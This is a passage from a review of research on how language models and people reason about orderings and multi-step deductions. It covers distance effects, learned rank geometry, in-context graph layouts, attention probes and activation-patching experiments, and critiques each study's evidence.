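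The geometric strategy is a form of the representation account. The algebraic strategy is a search only in a weak sense, because the solver chooses only which direction to start in, and both directions lead to the answer. Accuracy that falls with distance is therefore evidence that a model follows the links one by one, not that it picks steps at random. A model with complete reachable sets would show no effect of distance, because it could look up any pair directly.

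### Learning a scale from neighbors

Transformers trained only on neighboring pairs can learn to represent all the items on a single scale. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) trained one-layer transformers on only the adjacent pairs from hidden orderings of 10, 15 or 20 items and tested them on all the other pairs. As the models learned to order distant pairs, their embeddings of the items collapsed toward a line. With 15 items, positions on that line had a correlation of 0.96 with the true ranks.

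Singh explains the line by weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Suppose the model gives each item a score, which is its position along one direction, and each score must exceed the one below it by at least γ. Anything in an embedding outside that direction adds to the penalty without improving any answer, so the cheapest solution is a line. Packing the items as tightly as the rule allows and centering them on zero is also cheapest, which gives

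sᵢ = γ(i − (N − 1)/2)

for items numbered from 0 to N − 1. With five items and γ = 1, the scores are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. No training example compares the first item with the last, but their scores differ by 4, a wider margin than for any pair in training. Models that Singh trained without weight decay never formed the line.

The end items lay farther out than this formula predicts. Singh attributes this to their having one neighbor instead of two, but the proof already accounts for that and still gives equal spacing. A more likely reason is that the training loss has no fixed margin, so it keeps falling as the gaps widen. Weight decay limits the end gaps least, because widening an end gap moves mainly one item away from zero, while widening a middle gap moves many.

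Even when the models ordered every pair correctly, they were more confident about pairs that were farther apart. Equal accuracy at all distances can therefore hide a distance effect. The line was also temporary. With further training, the models got worse at distant pairs, so Singh's results describe each model when it performed best.

Singh then looked for similar lines in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a pretrained language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The best match with rank among the main directions in which its activations varied had a correlation of about 0.81 for digits and 0.41 for months. Words for sizes also showed some order. Singh takes the weak result for months as a sign that the calendar is a cycle, but with only 12 items, a correlation that large would occur by chance nearly one time in five. The directions for digits, months and sizes were almost at right angles to one another, so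 the model doesn't seem to have a common scale for order. Singh did not test whether the model uses any of these directions to compare things.

### When the premises are in the prompt

Geerts, Liu and colleagues compared orderings learned in weights with orderings given in context in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025). They trained two-layer transformers on orderings of seven images. When one ordering stayed fixed during training, the models learned it in their weights. They ordered distant pairs correctly and did better the farther apart two images were in the ordering.

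The results were different when every prompt listed the premises of a new ordering. Models trained only on questions about neighbors learned to find the matching premise and copy its answer. On other pairs, they beat chance only if one item was at an end of the ordering. Models also trained on distant pairs learned transitive inference, but their accuracy didn't rise with distance. We would expect this if the models represented complete reachable sets, although their confidence might still have varied with distance.

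Geerts and colleagues also pretrained some models to work out a linear equation from examples in the prompt. Given the premises of a new ordering, these models inferred the relations between items far apart in it, and did better the farther apart the items were. A transformer can therefore build something like a scale from premises in its prompt instead of stepping through them.

### Familiar and new orderings

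Russin and colleagues looked for both distance effects in the same networks. They first trained four-layer transformers to answer questions about orderings in the prompt by writing out steps from one premise to the next, then trained them on neighboring pairs from one fixed ordering of seven items. Accuracy rose with the distance between items on the fixed ordering but fell with distance on new orderings in the prompt, where distant pairs also needed more written steps.

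The effect on new orderings comes partly from training, because the researchers had taught the networks to walk along the chain. It also depends on what the networks write. In one variant, each step stated the relation inferred so far, such as "A is above C", instead of repeating a premise. Distant pairs then needed slightly *fewer* steps. A model can evidently write intermediate conclusions without showing the pattern that the algebraic strategy predicts.

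In a similar task, Russin and colleagues taught 40 people a group of aliens' preferences among seven objects, using 100 questions about neighboring pairs. When people answered from memory about these objects, their accuracy rose with distance, and typical response times stayed between 1.7 and 3.3 seconds. With new objects and the premises on screen, accuracy fell with distance, and response times rose from about 5 seconds for neighbors to 15 for the most distant pair. Of the 40 people, 39 slowed down with distance on the new objects, but only 22 showed both accuracy trends.

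The researchers then tested 22 open-weight language models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, on familiar and new orderings. The familiar orderings were real-world ones, such as countries by population, and the prompt gave no comparisons. The new orderings randomly assigned heights to 11 common first names or populations to 11 invented cities, and the prompt listed the 10 adjacent comparisons in scrambled order. The researchers excluded four models that did no better than chance on the familiar orderings. In 15 of the remaining 18, accuracy rose with distance on the familiar orderings and fell with distance on the new ones.

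These answers came from a single forward pass, so the decline doesn't depend on written steps. Russin and colleagues suggest that the fixed number of layers may limit how many links a model can join, or that training rarely teaches a method that works at larger distances. The number of layers alone seems unlikely to explain the decline in Qwen3-32B, because the decline appeared at distances of at most 6 and the model has 64 layers, which would be more than enough if each layer joined one link.

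In another test, the models could write up to 1,024 tokens before they answered. For each distance, the researchers found the smallest number of tokens at which accuracy reached 90% of its maximum. In 18 of 19 models, new orderings required more tokens than familiar ones, and the number required grew with distance.

This fits the algebraic strategy, but it would also happen if a model gradually wrote out the whole ordering, because it would usually connect nearby items before distant ones as it joined premises into longer chains. A published reasoning trace from Qwen3-32B seems to show this process. The prompt had reversed the order of US states by population, and the question was about two states four places apart. The model listed all ten premises and built overlapping chains that covered all 11 states before it gave the right answer. This resembles building the whole ordering more than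 finding the shortest path between two items, although it is only one trace.

Russin and colleagues argue that a model should walk along the chain of premises when an ordering is new, because ranking every item would use all the premises to answer one question. This argument holds only when there are few questions. With nine items and an average distance of 3.5, using all eight premises to rank the items first saves steps from the fourth question onward. Asking a model many questions about the same prompt would therefore be a useful test of whether it ever switches to ranking.

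The strategy a network learns also depends on its training data. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks on 100 conflicting orderings of the same items and varied how often each ordering appeared. Networks that saw many orderings about equally often did better on new orderings, while networks that saw mostly one did better on familiar ones. Networks did well on both when the most common ordering made up roughly 61% to 92% of the examples.

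### Prior knowledge against the prompt

A familiar ordering stored in a model's weights can conflict with the ordering in its prompt. If a prompt says that trucks are larger than windmills, for example, the stored scale and the premises give different answers. Psychologists use the term content effects for changes in reasoning that depend on what the premises are about and not on their logical form. Russin and colleagues explain these effects as competition between the two strategies.

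When the prompt reversed a common ordering and the small networks answered without writing out steps, they usually followed the ordering stored in their weights, so they scored below chance on distant pairs. Writing out steps shifted their answers toward the prompt's ordering, and more distant pairs needed more steps.

In an experiment with 99 people, each question gave eight statements about the weights of nine animals. For 49 people, the statements matched reality, accuracy rose with distance, and the median response time was 1.9 seconds. The other 50 saw shuffled orderings. Their accuracy fell with distance, and their median response time was 10.3 seconds. Half the shuffled questions had the same answer as in reality. At distances of 2 to 6, people got 83–87% of these right, but only 56–61% of the questions whose answers contradicted reality. More people in the shuffled group quit or answered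 at chance, but the main results held when the researchers included those who finished but answered at chance.

Language models were also affected by whether the comparisons in the prompt matched reality, even though they were instructed to use only those comparisons. Each of the 22 models answered questions about five real-world quantities, for 110 combinations of model and quantity. In 81 combinations, direct answers were more accurate when the comparisons matched reality than when they were reversed. In 89, writing up to 1,024 tokens before answering raised accuracy on reversed prompts by at least 10 percentage points.

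*ReCogLab* (Liu, Prior and colleagues, 2025) had found a similar effect in earlier models, including Gemini Pro and GPT-4o. The models were most accurate when comparisons of size or weight matched reality, least accurate when they contradicted it, and in between when random strings replaced the names. Some scored below chance on the contradictory comparisons, so they must have been using prior knowledge and not just failing to follow the premises.

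Prior knowledge can also enter the written reasoning. In one of Russin and colleagues' reversed prompts, Qwen2.5-32B joined two correct chains with the claim that Texas has more people than Kansas. This is true, but the prompt implied the opposite, and the model reached the wrong answer. More steps don't help if a model fills a gap between premises with something it learned in training.

### Disrupting each strategy

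Russin and colleagues tested whether the strategies use different parts of a model by trying to disable them separately in the small networks and in Qwen3-32B. They located the direction in the activations that tracked an item's rank in a familiar ordering and erased it at every layer. In a second intervention, they identified the attention heads that attended most to the relevant premises during written reasoning, 2 of the 32 heads in each small network and 32 of the 4,096 in Qwen3-32B, and replaced each head's output with its average.

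Erasing the rank direction mainly reduced accuracy on familiar orderings, while disabling the heads mainly reduced accuracy after written reasoning. Erasing a random direction or disabling random heads in Qwen3-32B had little effect.

These results distinguish knowledge in the weights from information in the prompt more clearly than they distinguish placing names on a scale from following the comparisons one by one. The rank direction came from familiar orderings, so erasing it doesn't test whether the model builds a new scale for the names in a prompt. Disabling the heads that read the premises would harm any method that uses the prompt, including one that builds a scale.

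The small networks give stronger evidence that a scale drives the answers. When Russin and colleagues inverted the rank direction, accuracy on the familiar ordering fell below chance and the distance effect reversed. Writing a different ordering into that direction shifted the networks' direct answers toward the new ordering. In Qwen3-32B, inversion did not push accuracy below chance, and writing in a new ordering changed the answers only slightly. The larger model's answers apparently depend on information in that direction, but the ranks may not come from there alone.

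The strategies may also compete during learning. In a 2006 experiment, people who took midazolam, a drug that temporarily impairs explicit memory, did better afterward on pairs they hadn't studied, though each group had only 11 people. Russin and colleagues imitated the drug's effect by disabling the premise-reading heads while their networks learned a fixed ordering. The networks became better at that ordering and worse at new ones. Disabling random heads had some of the same effects, so the mechanism is less clear than the parallel suggests.

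### Distance effects without a scale

Russin and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Rane and colleagues and by Wu and Deng, that found the *ordinary* distance effect in language models given the premises in the prompt. The models may have built a scale, as Geerts and colleagues' networks could after practice with linear equations, but accuracy can also rise with distance for a much simpler reason.

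Suppose a model can identify the tallest and shortest of seven people, because each appears in only one premise, but guesses when a pair includes neither of them. It would be right 70% of the time at distance 2, 75% at distance 3, 83% at distance 4 and 100% at distances 5 and 6. Its accuracy rises with distance because distant pairs are more likely to include the tallest or shortest person. Geerts and colleagues' networks used this shortcut, which also works in Jiang and Zhai's ordering test.

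Russin and colleagues found that some language models did better on pairs near the ends of an ordering, so they used orderings of 11 items and asked only about the middle seven. This makes the shortcut a poor explanation for their language-model results. It could still explain part of the ordinary distance effect in their human experiment, which included the ends of the learned ordering. People in that experiment were accurate on every pair containing the lowest-ranked object.

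The prompt may also matter. Russin and colleagues tried 54 prompts and kept the format with the highest direct accuracy on new orderings. Geerts and colleagues report that language models showed more transitive inference when asked to imagine the items along a line than when asked to imagine a circle, especially when the premises contradicted reality. A distance effect might reverse under a different prompt, so testing one format isn't enough to establish how a model usually handles an ordering.

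### From orderings to branching proofs

An ordering is much simpler than a problem with forks. A single scale can represent an ordering, but not branching categories such as Rex's. An ordering also has no wrong branches to follow, so falling accuracy on orderings measures the difficulty of adding hops rather than choosing between branches.

ReCogLab includes a task with branching, in which models read about friendships and work out the shortest path between two people. Friendship has no direction, so a model can't find the answer by ranking people. In networks of 10 people, most models did well at any distance. In larger networks, they were reliable only up to about six links. Within that range, the accuracy of Gemini Pro and GPT-4o held up as the networks grew to 70 people. The limit therefore seems to depend more on the number of links than on the amount of text, although longer paths also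 give a model more to count.

Liu and colleagues also gave models branching sets of comparisons in which some pairs had no definite order, with "unknown" as a possible answer. Many models answered "yes" too often. A model that placed all items on a single scale would also give definite answers about unrelated items, but it should answer "no" about as often as "yes", so a scale doesn't explain this bias. A more direct test would have models compare unrelated items at different depths in the branching structure. A model using one scale should become more confident in its false rankings as the difference in depth grows, whereas a model following the links should find no path between the items, whatever their depths.

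## Deductive structure read from activations

Accuracy gives only indirect evidence of how a model handles a branching proof, so researchers have also looked for proofs, maps and searches in the attention and activations of pretrained models. Most of the evidence comes from reading attention and activations without changing them. How strongly it supports deduction depends on whether something simpler could have produced the same results.

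### A derivation in the attention patterns

*Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to recover, from attention alone, the derivation behind a model's answer. Hou, Li and colleagues applied their method, MechanisticProbe, to OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA.

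LLaMA computes millions of attention weights for a 100-token prompt. The researchers reduced them to about one number per statement per layer, which measures how strongly the question attends to that statement. The probe uses these numbers first to classify each statement as useful or useless for the proof, and then to predict the height of each useful statement in the derivation. Height is 0 for the statements the proof starts from and higher for those it uses later.

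Both stages use a nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels a new case by finding the most similar known cases and so has little capacity to learn the task itself. As a control, the researchers ran the same classifier on a model with random weights. If F is the classifier's F1 score, the probing score is

S = (F_trained − F_random) / (1 − F_random).

A score of 0 means the trained model's attention was no more useful than the random model's, and a score of 1 means perfect recovery.

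Hou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers, training a separate copy for each k from 1 to 8. A model can do this in two stages, by picking out the k smallest numbers and then taking the largest of those. The fine-tuned copies were right 91–99.6% of the time, and their probing scores were 77–94% for the first stage and 88–98% for the second. Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 got no answers right, and its probing scores were at most 26% and 21%. In the fine-tuned copies, the lower layers attended to the k smallest numbers, and the second-stage score became high only at layer 10 of 12. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers removed the 10% of attention heads that focused most on numbers of a particular rank.

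The results for LLaMA on ProofWriter, the dataset of facts and rules in English, are less clear. The table shows results on one-hop problems, first for LLaMA with four worked examples in the prompt and then for a fine-tuned version that answered every question correctly.

| Statements in the prompt | Accuracy, four examples | Useful statements, four examples | Heights, four examples | Useful statements, fine-tuned | Heights, fine-tuned |
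|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.1% | 44.8% | 93.3% | 48.1% | 96.2% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 27.4% | 83.8% | 40.1% | 96.4% |
| 16 | 89.6% | 17.2% | 77.9% | 21.1% | 89.3% |
| 24 | 86.1% | 9.4% | 80.3% | 17.3% | 94.4% |

When given 24 statements, the fine-tuned model made no mistakes, but the probe could barely identify which ones the model needed. Averaging across attention heads may have hidden the signal from a few specialized heads, or the model may have selected the statements by some means other than attention from the question.

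The scores for height are high, but the task was easy. The researchers kept only problems with derivations of at most one hop, which made up 70% of the dataset. A one-hop proof probably combines a fact with a rule, so the probe may only have had to distinguish facts from rules. The experiment therefore can't show that LLaMA chains deductions internally. It also doesn't address search, because the probe tests for the finished derivation, not for branches the model might have considered.

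On a set of school science questions, the probe identified useful statements with scores above 96%, but LLaMA answered only about 56% of the questions correctly. A model can evidently attend to the right premises and still get the answer wrong. Across random samples of ProofWriter questions, accuracy correlated at 0.71 with the probe's score for heights and at 0.27 with its score for useful statements. Easier questions could have raised both accuracy and the probing scores.

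### A graph in the prompt becomes a layout

A model might instead represent how everything in its prompt connects. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, tested this by randomly assigning common words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" to the points of a graph. For a square grid, they took a random walk between neighboring points and gave Llama-3.1-8B the list of words along the walk. For a ring, they listed random pairs of neighbors. The model had to predict a word that could come next. The random walk was in the data, as in Wang and colleagues' work.

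The researchers averaged each word's activations over the last 50 words of the prompt. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. With a long enough prompt, the words' positions along the first two directions in the later layers recognizably formed the grid or ring. In one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides by layer 26, as the ring required.

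To measure the fit without relying on pictures, they used Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between linked words:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖².

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are linked and 0 if not. Suppose "apple" links to "car" and "car" links to "bird". If we count each link once, placing "apple", "car" and "bird" at 0, 1 and 2 gives an energy of 2, and placing them at 0, 2 and 1 gives 5. The energy fell as the prompt grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. Giving every word the same activations would also minimize the energy, so the researchers rescaled the activations to rule that out and got similar but noisier results.

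They also checked whether the model could simply be copying. If it needed to see a word only once to know a valid successor, its accuracy after l words from a graph of n points would be about

1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ,

which is 87% for 50 words and 25 points. The model's accuracy instead rose slowly at first and then quickly, and a version of the formula that requires two sightings didn't fit either. This rules out perfect copying after one or two sightings. It doesn't rule out a copying mechanism that becomes more reliable with repetition.

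A layout could also form without the model working out the overall shape of the graph. In a random walk, the word before "apple" is always one of its neighbors, so attention to the previous word mixes neighbors' activations together. Suppose each word starts with an unrelated vector e of length 1 and ends up with

h(v) = e(v) + ½ × (the average of e over v's neighbors).

On a ring of ten words, the dot product of two words' vectors is then 0.5 for neighbors, about 0.06 for words two steps apart and 0 for words farther apart. The first two principal components of these vectors trace the ring. A model that stores only the links between neighboring words could therefore appear to represent the whole ring. Mixing in only the previous word wouldn't explain why the layout keeps improving in long prompts, but the model could also mix in neighbors from a word's earlier appearances.

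In the follow-up *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks from two graphs in one prompt. At intermediate mixtures, the activations contained both graphs' layouts at once, in perpendicular directions. They consider this hard to explain by copying alone and conclude that the model infers structure and copies recent transitions in parallel.

Prior knowledge persists here too. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the first two principal components still showed the ordinary week, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. But the model learned to follow the new ring when the prompt was long enough.

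Like the maps that Noroozizadeh and colleagues found in models' weights, these layouts don't show whether a model represents the direction of a link, because the links in these graphs run both ways.

### Whether models can use the layout

A model that has a map should be able to use it for more than predicting the next word. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation deployable in a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response, and inert if researchers can decode it but the model doesn't use it. Using grids and lines of 16 or 25 words, they found similar layouts in three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and in the Allen Institute's OLMo-2-13B.

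In the first test, the models had to continue a walk. They reliably chose a valid next word when the walk formed the start of their own reply, but often failed when it was in the user's message, although the layout was just as clear. This difference makes sense if the successful predictions came from copying what had followed the last word earlier in the prompt. Copying is easiest when the model continues directly from that word, but when the walk is in the user's message, other tokens come in between. The layout may have contributed little in either case.

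In the second test, the models had to apply a rule to the graph. After the walk, the prompt gave examples pairing each word with the word two places below it in the grid, and the model had to do the same for a new word. All the open models did poorly, with their best accuracy, about 40%, on the smaller grid.

Even that figure may overstate the model's ability. In a 4 × 4 grid, only eight words have another word two places below them, and the prompt used six of these pairs as examples. Once the question names a seventh starting word, only three words have not appeared in the examples or the question. A model that guessed among those three would be right a third of the time without knowing where any word is.

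When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75% on the smaller grid, so the difficulty of the rule doesn't explain their failure. Lepori and colleagues also found that the layout was less accurate when the same words appeared in the examples than when they appeared in the walk. The models apparently didn't transfer the layout to the examples, where they needed it.

Written reasoning helped only partly. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and two Gemini 2.5 models had some success with lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The Gemini models were almost perfect when the prompt stated the coordinates, so they could apply the rule once they had a usable map. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The open models' results are good evidence that a clear layout in the activations doesn't guarantee that a model can reason with it.

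### Reasoning as a path through activation space

In *The Geometry of Reasoning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how activations change during a proof. They argue that reasoning in language models is a smooth flow that logic controls, "not merely a random walk on graphs."

Their method treats each step of a written proof as a point. To find it, they average the final layer's activations over the tokens in that step, with all the earlier steps in the model's context. If yₜ is the point for step t, they compare proofs in three ways:

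- **Position** is yₜ itself.
- **Velocity** is the change from one step to the next, yₜ − yₜ₋₁.
- **Curvature** is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle through three successive points. It is zero if the points lie on a straight line and grows as the path bends more tightly.

GPT-5 generated 30 logical structures of 8 to 16 steps and rewrote each one for 20 topics, such as sports and weather, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. The researchers then measured the similarity between proofs that shared a logical structure, a topic or a language. The table shows the similarity scores for Qwen3 0.6B, with 1 being a perfect match.

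| Measure | Same logic | Same topic | Same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Velocity | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Velocity, steps shuffled | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Curvature, steps shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Position mostly reflects language, while velocity and curvature match best when the logic is the same. The pattern held in five other models from the Qwen and Llama families. Something about the sequence of steps therefore affects the activations in similar ways across topics and languages. However, a velocity similarity of 0.17 is low.

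That something may not be logic, because two versions of the same proof also share a sequence of sentence types. If the third step is a conditional and the fourth introduces an assumption in one version, the same is probably true in the other. Shuffling the steps disrupts both the sequence and the logic, so it can't separate their effects. A better control would keep the form of every sentence but change one premise so that the conclusion no longer follows.

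Probes can detect a problem's format instead of the type of reasoning it requires. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive problems with 100% accuracy from activations about four-fifths of the way through a model. The result passed a permutation test, which checks whether a probe would do as well with the labels scrambled. But the three kinds of problem also had different formats, and the format differences accounted for all of the separation.

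The claim about random walks has a more basic problem, because the models only read proofs written by GPT-5 and didn't have to find any themselves. Zhou and colleagues say they study understanding, not generation, and can't relate their measures to accuracy. Suppose a random walker wrote that Rex is a dumpus, then a rompus, and finally went back and reached tumpus. If someone rewrote that proof in four languages and on 20 topics, every version would have the same steps in the same order, so their velocities should match as well as those of versions of a direct proof.

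Smoothness doesn't help either, because we can draw a smooth curve through any finite set of distinct points. In Wang and colleagues' theory, which the paper cites as an example of the graph view, a model combines many weighted paths rather than wandering along one. The data show that activations track something about the form of a proof, but don't test whether a model finds proofs by a random walk.

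### Navigation without an accurate map

The evidence is different for a task where the model has to find a path itself. In *How do LLMs Solve Multi-step Reasoning?*, Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.1-8B, the same model in which Park and colleagues found layouts, on a graph-navigation problem that normally requires several steps of search. They looked for signs of two standard procedures, depth-first search and breadth-first search. Breadth-first search checks everything one step away, then everything two steps away, and so on.

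The researchers extracted possible sequences of graph points from the activations in successive layers and compared them with the order in which each procedure would visit the points. The sequences supported neither procedure. Attention shifted gradually toward the correct path as the model processed the prompt, and the activations for the goal moved away from those for a competing point. The researchers suggest that the model relies on shifts that depend on its policy (its tendency to choose particular moves in particular situations), and conclude that it does not seem to rely on an accurate map or a step-by-step search.

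This resembles the small models of Khona and colleagues, which moved toward the goal by scoring the possible next steps. It is also compatible with Park and colleagues' result, since a model could form a layout from a long random walk and still not use a layout to navigate.

However, the test for search checks only for breadth-first and depth-first order. Saparov and colleagues' small models follow neither, because they search from every point at once and merge the results. A large model that did the same could fail both comparisons, so the study is better evidence against these two procedures than against search in general. The researchers would also find reachable sets hard to recognize if they were looking for an ordinary map.

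### Changes of mind in a looped model

Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, can repeat a block of four layers many times before it produces a token, which lets it do extra computation without writing anything. Its developers trained it with varying numbers of repetitions, so researchers can stop it after any repetition and see the answer it would have given, without training a probe to read its internal state.

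Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, tracked a model's probabilities for the four options in each of 260 multiple-choice questions over 30 repetitions, averaging over 25 orderings of the options. At first, the model gave all the options similar probabilities. It then favored one, and either became more confident in it or switched to another. For example, when asked what starfish are, it first favored "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm".

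Cui and Ye say a model backtracks if it favors one answer for at least three repetitions, later favors another for at least three, and gives the second as its final answer. The model backtracked in 32% of cases. The abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question 72% of the time, the next closest 22% and the least similar 6%. The new answer was correct in 52% of switches.

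These shares add up to 100% without any switches away from the correct answer. Either the model never made such a switch or the figures leave them out, which matters for judging how useful backtracking is. A model that switched from a wrong answer to one of the other three at random would be right a third of the time, so 52% is a moderate improvement over chance. Cui and Ye report that accuracy was 34% higher in cases with backtracking, but those cases may involve different questions from the cases without it.

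The researchers also replaced the plausible wrong options with obviously unrelated ones. The model's probabilities took 54% more repetitions to settle with the plausible options than with the unrelated ones. Switching to unrelated options therefore reduced the repetitions by about 35%, not the 54% stated in the abstract. When none of the options was correct, the probabilities stayed spread out.

These results show that the model's preferred answer can change in a consistent way during its internal computation. It is less clear that this is search. A model that gradually adds up evidence could behave the same way if superficial similarity to the question affected it early and more relevant information affected it later. Equal probabilities at the start might mean only that the model has not computed much yet, rather than that it is exploring all four options. The questions included factual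 recall and arithmetic as well as multi-step logic, and the researchers decoded only the answers. To find search in a proof like Rex's, they would need to decode intermediate conclusions and see the model represent dumpus, drop it and move to yumpus.

### When the activations and the answers disagree

A model's activations can contain the right answer even when its output is wrong. Jiang and Zhai found an extreme case in Qwen3.5-9B, which answered "yes" to almost all of their questions about people in a line, even though a linear probe could read the correct answer from its activations. The probe's AUROC was 1.00 for the original wording and 0.92 to 1.00 for the reworded versions. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random question whose correct answer is "yes" higher than a random one whose correct answer is "no", so 0.5 is guessing and 1.00 is perfect.

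For these questions, the relevant information was present in the model's activations, but the model failed to turn it into the right output. A test based only on answers would have underestimated what the activations contained.

The probe decoded the answer, though, not the order of the people. A single premise can settle these questions, so the activations could contain the answer even if the model made no chain of deductions. The experiment used lines of at most 32 people and 200 matched pairs of problems for each relation. Jiang and Zhai caution that their probes cover one model family and don't explain the errors of the commercial models they tested.

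A probe for validity can also go wrong if the premises are about familiar things. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and its conclusion is plausible if it fits what we know of the world. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* reports that models represent both properties linearly, in closely aligned directions, so the probe might pick up plausibility instead. In models where the two directions were more closely aligned, judgments of validity depended more on whether the conclusion was believable. Invented categories such as zumpus help avoid this problem.

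The opposite mismatch occurs in *Before the Choice* (2026), where a model could choose competently between two actions, but a probe failed to find the relational information the researchers were looking for. The probe's accuracy on their paired measure was 0.020, while a baseline that used no activations, only seven features of the text and the model's choice, reached 0.195. If the researchers had compared a more successful probe only with chance, they might have credited the activations with information that was available from the text and the choice. The probe's failure also doesn't show that the model didn't represent the relational information, because the researchers later found that the probe's design made it insensitive to the identities of the labels.

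With an improved design, the researchers could decode what would follow the action the model chose, but they detected no additional signal for what would follow the other action. If a model compares two branches by exploring both, we might expect traces of each. This model may have explored only one, or it may have discarded the other by the late stage they examined. The researchers describe the finding as exploratory and limited to their type of decoder.

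## Editing internal states to see whether deductions depend on them

A model's activations can contain a clear map of the problem, or even the right answer, without that information affecting what the model writes, so researchers also edit activations and check whether the answer changes. In pretrained models, they have mostly tested single facts and single rules, and much less often chains of deductions.

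### Activation patching

The standard method, activation patching, copies part of one run of a model into another, like the swaps in tests of causal abstraction. Suppose we give a model these two prompts, which leave out the fork in Rex's problem, and ask where Rex's chain of categories ends:

> **A.** Rex is a zumpus. Every zumpus is a yumpus. Every yumpus is a tumpus. Every dumpus is a rompus.
>
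> **B.** Rex is a zumpus. Every zumpus is a dumpus. Every yumpus is a rompus. Every dumpus is a tumpus.

The right answer is "tumpus" both times, but Rex gets there through yumpus in A and through dumpus in B.

We run the model on B and save its activations. Then we run it on A, replace the activations at one token in one layer with the saved ones, and let the later layers continue from there. Suppose the saved activations come from the last token of B, in a middle layer. If they contain the finished conclusion, the model will answer "tumpus", as it did on B. If they contain the intermediate conclusion that Rex is a dumpus, the later layers will apply A's rule about dumpuses, and the answer will be "rompus". That answer doesn't follow from either prompt, so it would be good evidence that the model takes two steps and uses the result of the first in the second.

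Sentence position could also explain "rompus". The rule about dumpuses is the fourth sentence in both prompts, so the saved state might only mark the fourth sentence as the one to use. To check, we can swap the last two sentences of B, which puts its rule about dumpuses third. If the state only marks position, the model should then use the third sentence of A, which is about yumpuses and leads to "tumpus".

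| What the copied state contains | Answer to A, B in its original order | Answer to A, last two sentences of B swapped |
|---|---|---|
| The finished conclusion, tumpus | tumpus | tumpus |
| The intermediate category, dumpus | rompus | rompus |
| The position of the sentence to use | rompus | tumpus |

The result also depends on where we make the copy. Copying the activations of the premises before the first layer amounts to editing the prompt, and copying the last token's activations after the final layer just replaces the answer. The informative copies are in between, so researchers usually try many layers and tokens.

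### Finding a fact by its place in the prompt

A state could plausibly mark a sentence's position. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave models short lists of facts, such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", and asked what one person eats. The activations after the question mainly reflected where the relevant fact came in the list, not whom the question named. Zhou also led the work on paths through activation space.

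Zhou describes the state at the last token of the prompt as

h(C, q) = c + aₚ + ε,

where C is the list, q is the question and p is the position of the fact it asks about. The term c depends on the list, aₚ is an address that all lists share, and ε is whatever remains. Switching the question from the first fact to the second should therefore change the state by a₂ − a₁ in any list. Zhou estimated this difference by averaging over many lists and called it an ordinal vector. Adding it to a question about Petra in a new list should make the model answer with Freya's food.

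The table shows how often such edits produced the intended answer in lists of four facts. The first three rows are for tests of the ordinal vector, and the last two are for edits that replace the whole state with one from another list.

| Edit | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal vector from other lists | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Random direction of the same length | at most 0.01% | at most 0.01% | at most 0.01% |
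| Change measured in the list itself | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |
| State from another list, question about the intended fact | 80.9% | 72.0% | 51.3% |
| State from another list, question about the original fact | 1.7% | 13.9% | 6.1% |

The test in the fourth row uses the same logic as the "rompus" test. The copied state came from a list with different foods, but the model usually answered with a food from the new list. The state therefore carried the position of the fact to read rather than the answer from the original list.

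This edit works only in certain layers. In one set of prompts for Gemma, the ordinal vector succeeded 44.3% of the time after block 22 and never after block 23. By block 23, copying a state also began to transfer the other list's answer, and the model gave the first token of that answer 67% of the time. One reply, "baked apple crumble", took its first word from one list and the rest from the other.

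The addresses follow the order of facts, not the order of names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person named but belongs to the second fact. In Qwen, a vector chosen by the order of facts produced the intended answer in 65.3% of such cases, while one chosen by the order of names never did.

An address counts as a representation by Harding's criteria, because it carries information, the model uses it, and it could point to the wrong fact. But it represents where a fact is, and little about the relation the fact states. A vector estimated from sentences about eating worked nearly as well for five other relations once Zhou adjusted its length. The state does vary with which side of a relation a question asks about. For facts such as "Alice loves Bob", it varied mostly with the combination of the fact's position and whether the question asked for the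 person who loves or the person loved. A model needs that distinction to tell "every zumpus is a yumpus" from its converse.

An address can only lead to something the prompt states. No sentence in Rex's problem states that every zumpus is a tumpus, so that relation has no position in the order of mention. A model that relied on addresses would have to find the rule about zumpuses, read "yumpus" from it, and use that word to find the next rule. This is consistent with both accounts, since a model searching at random also has to look up its next step. Each of Zhou's questions can be answered from a single sentence, so they involve no deduction and no forks.

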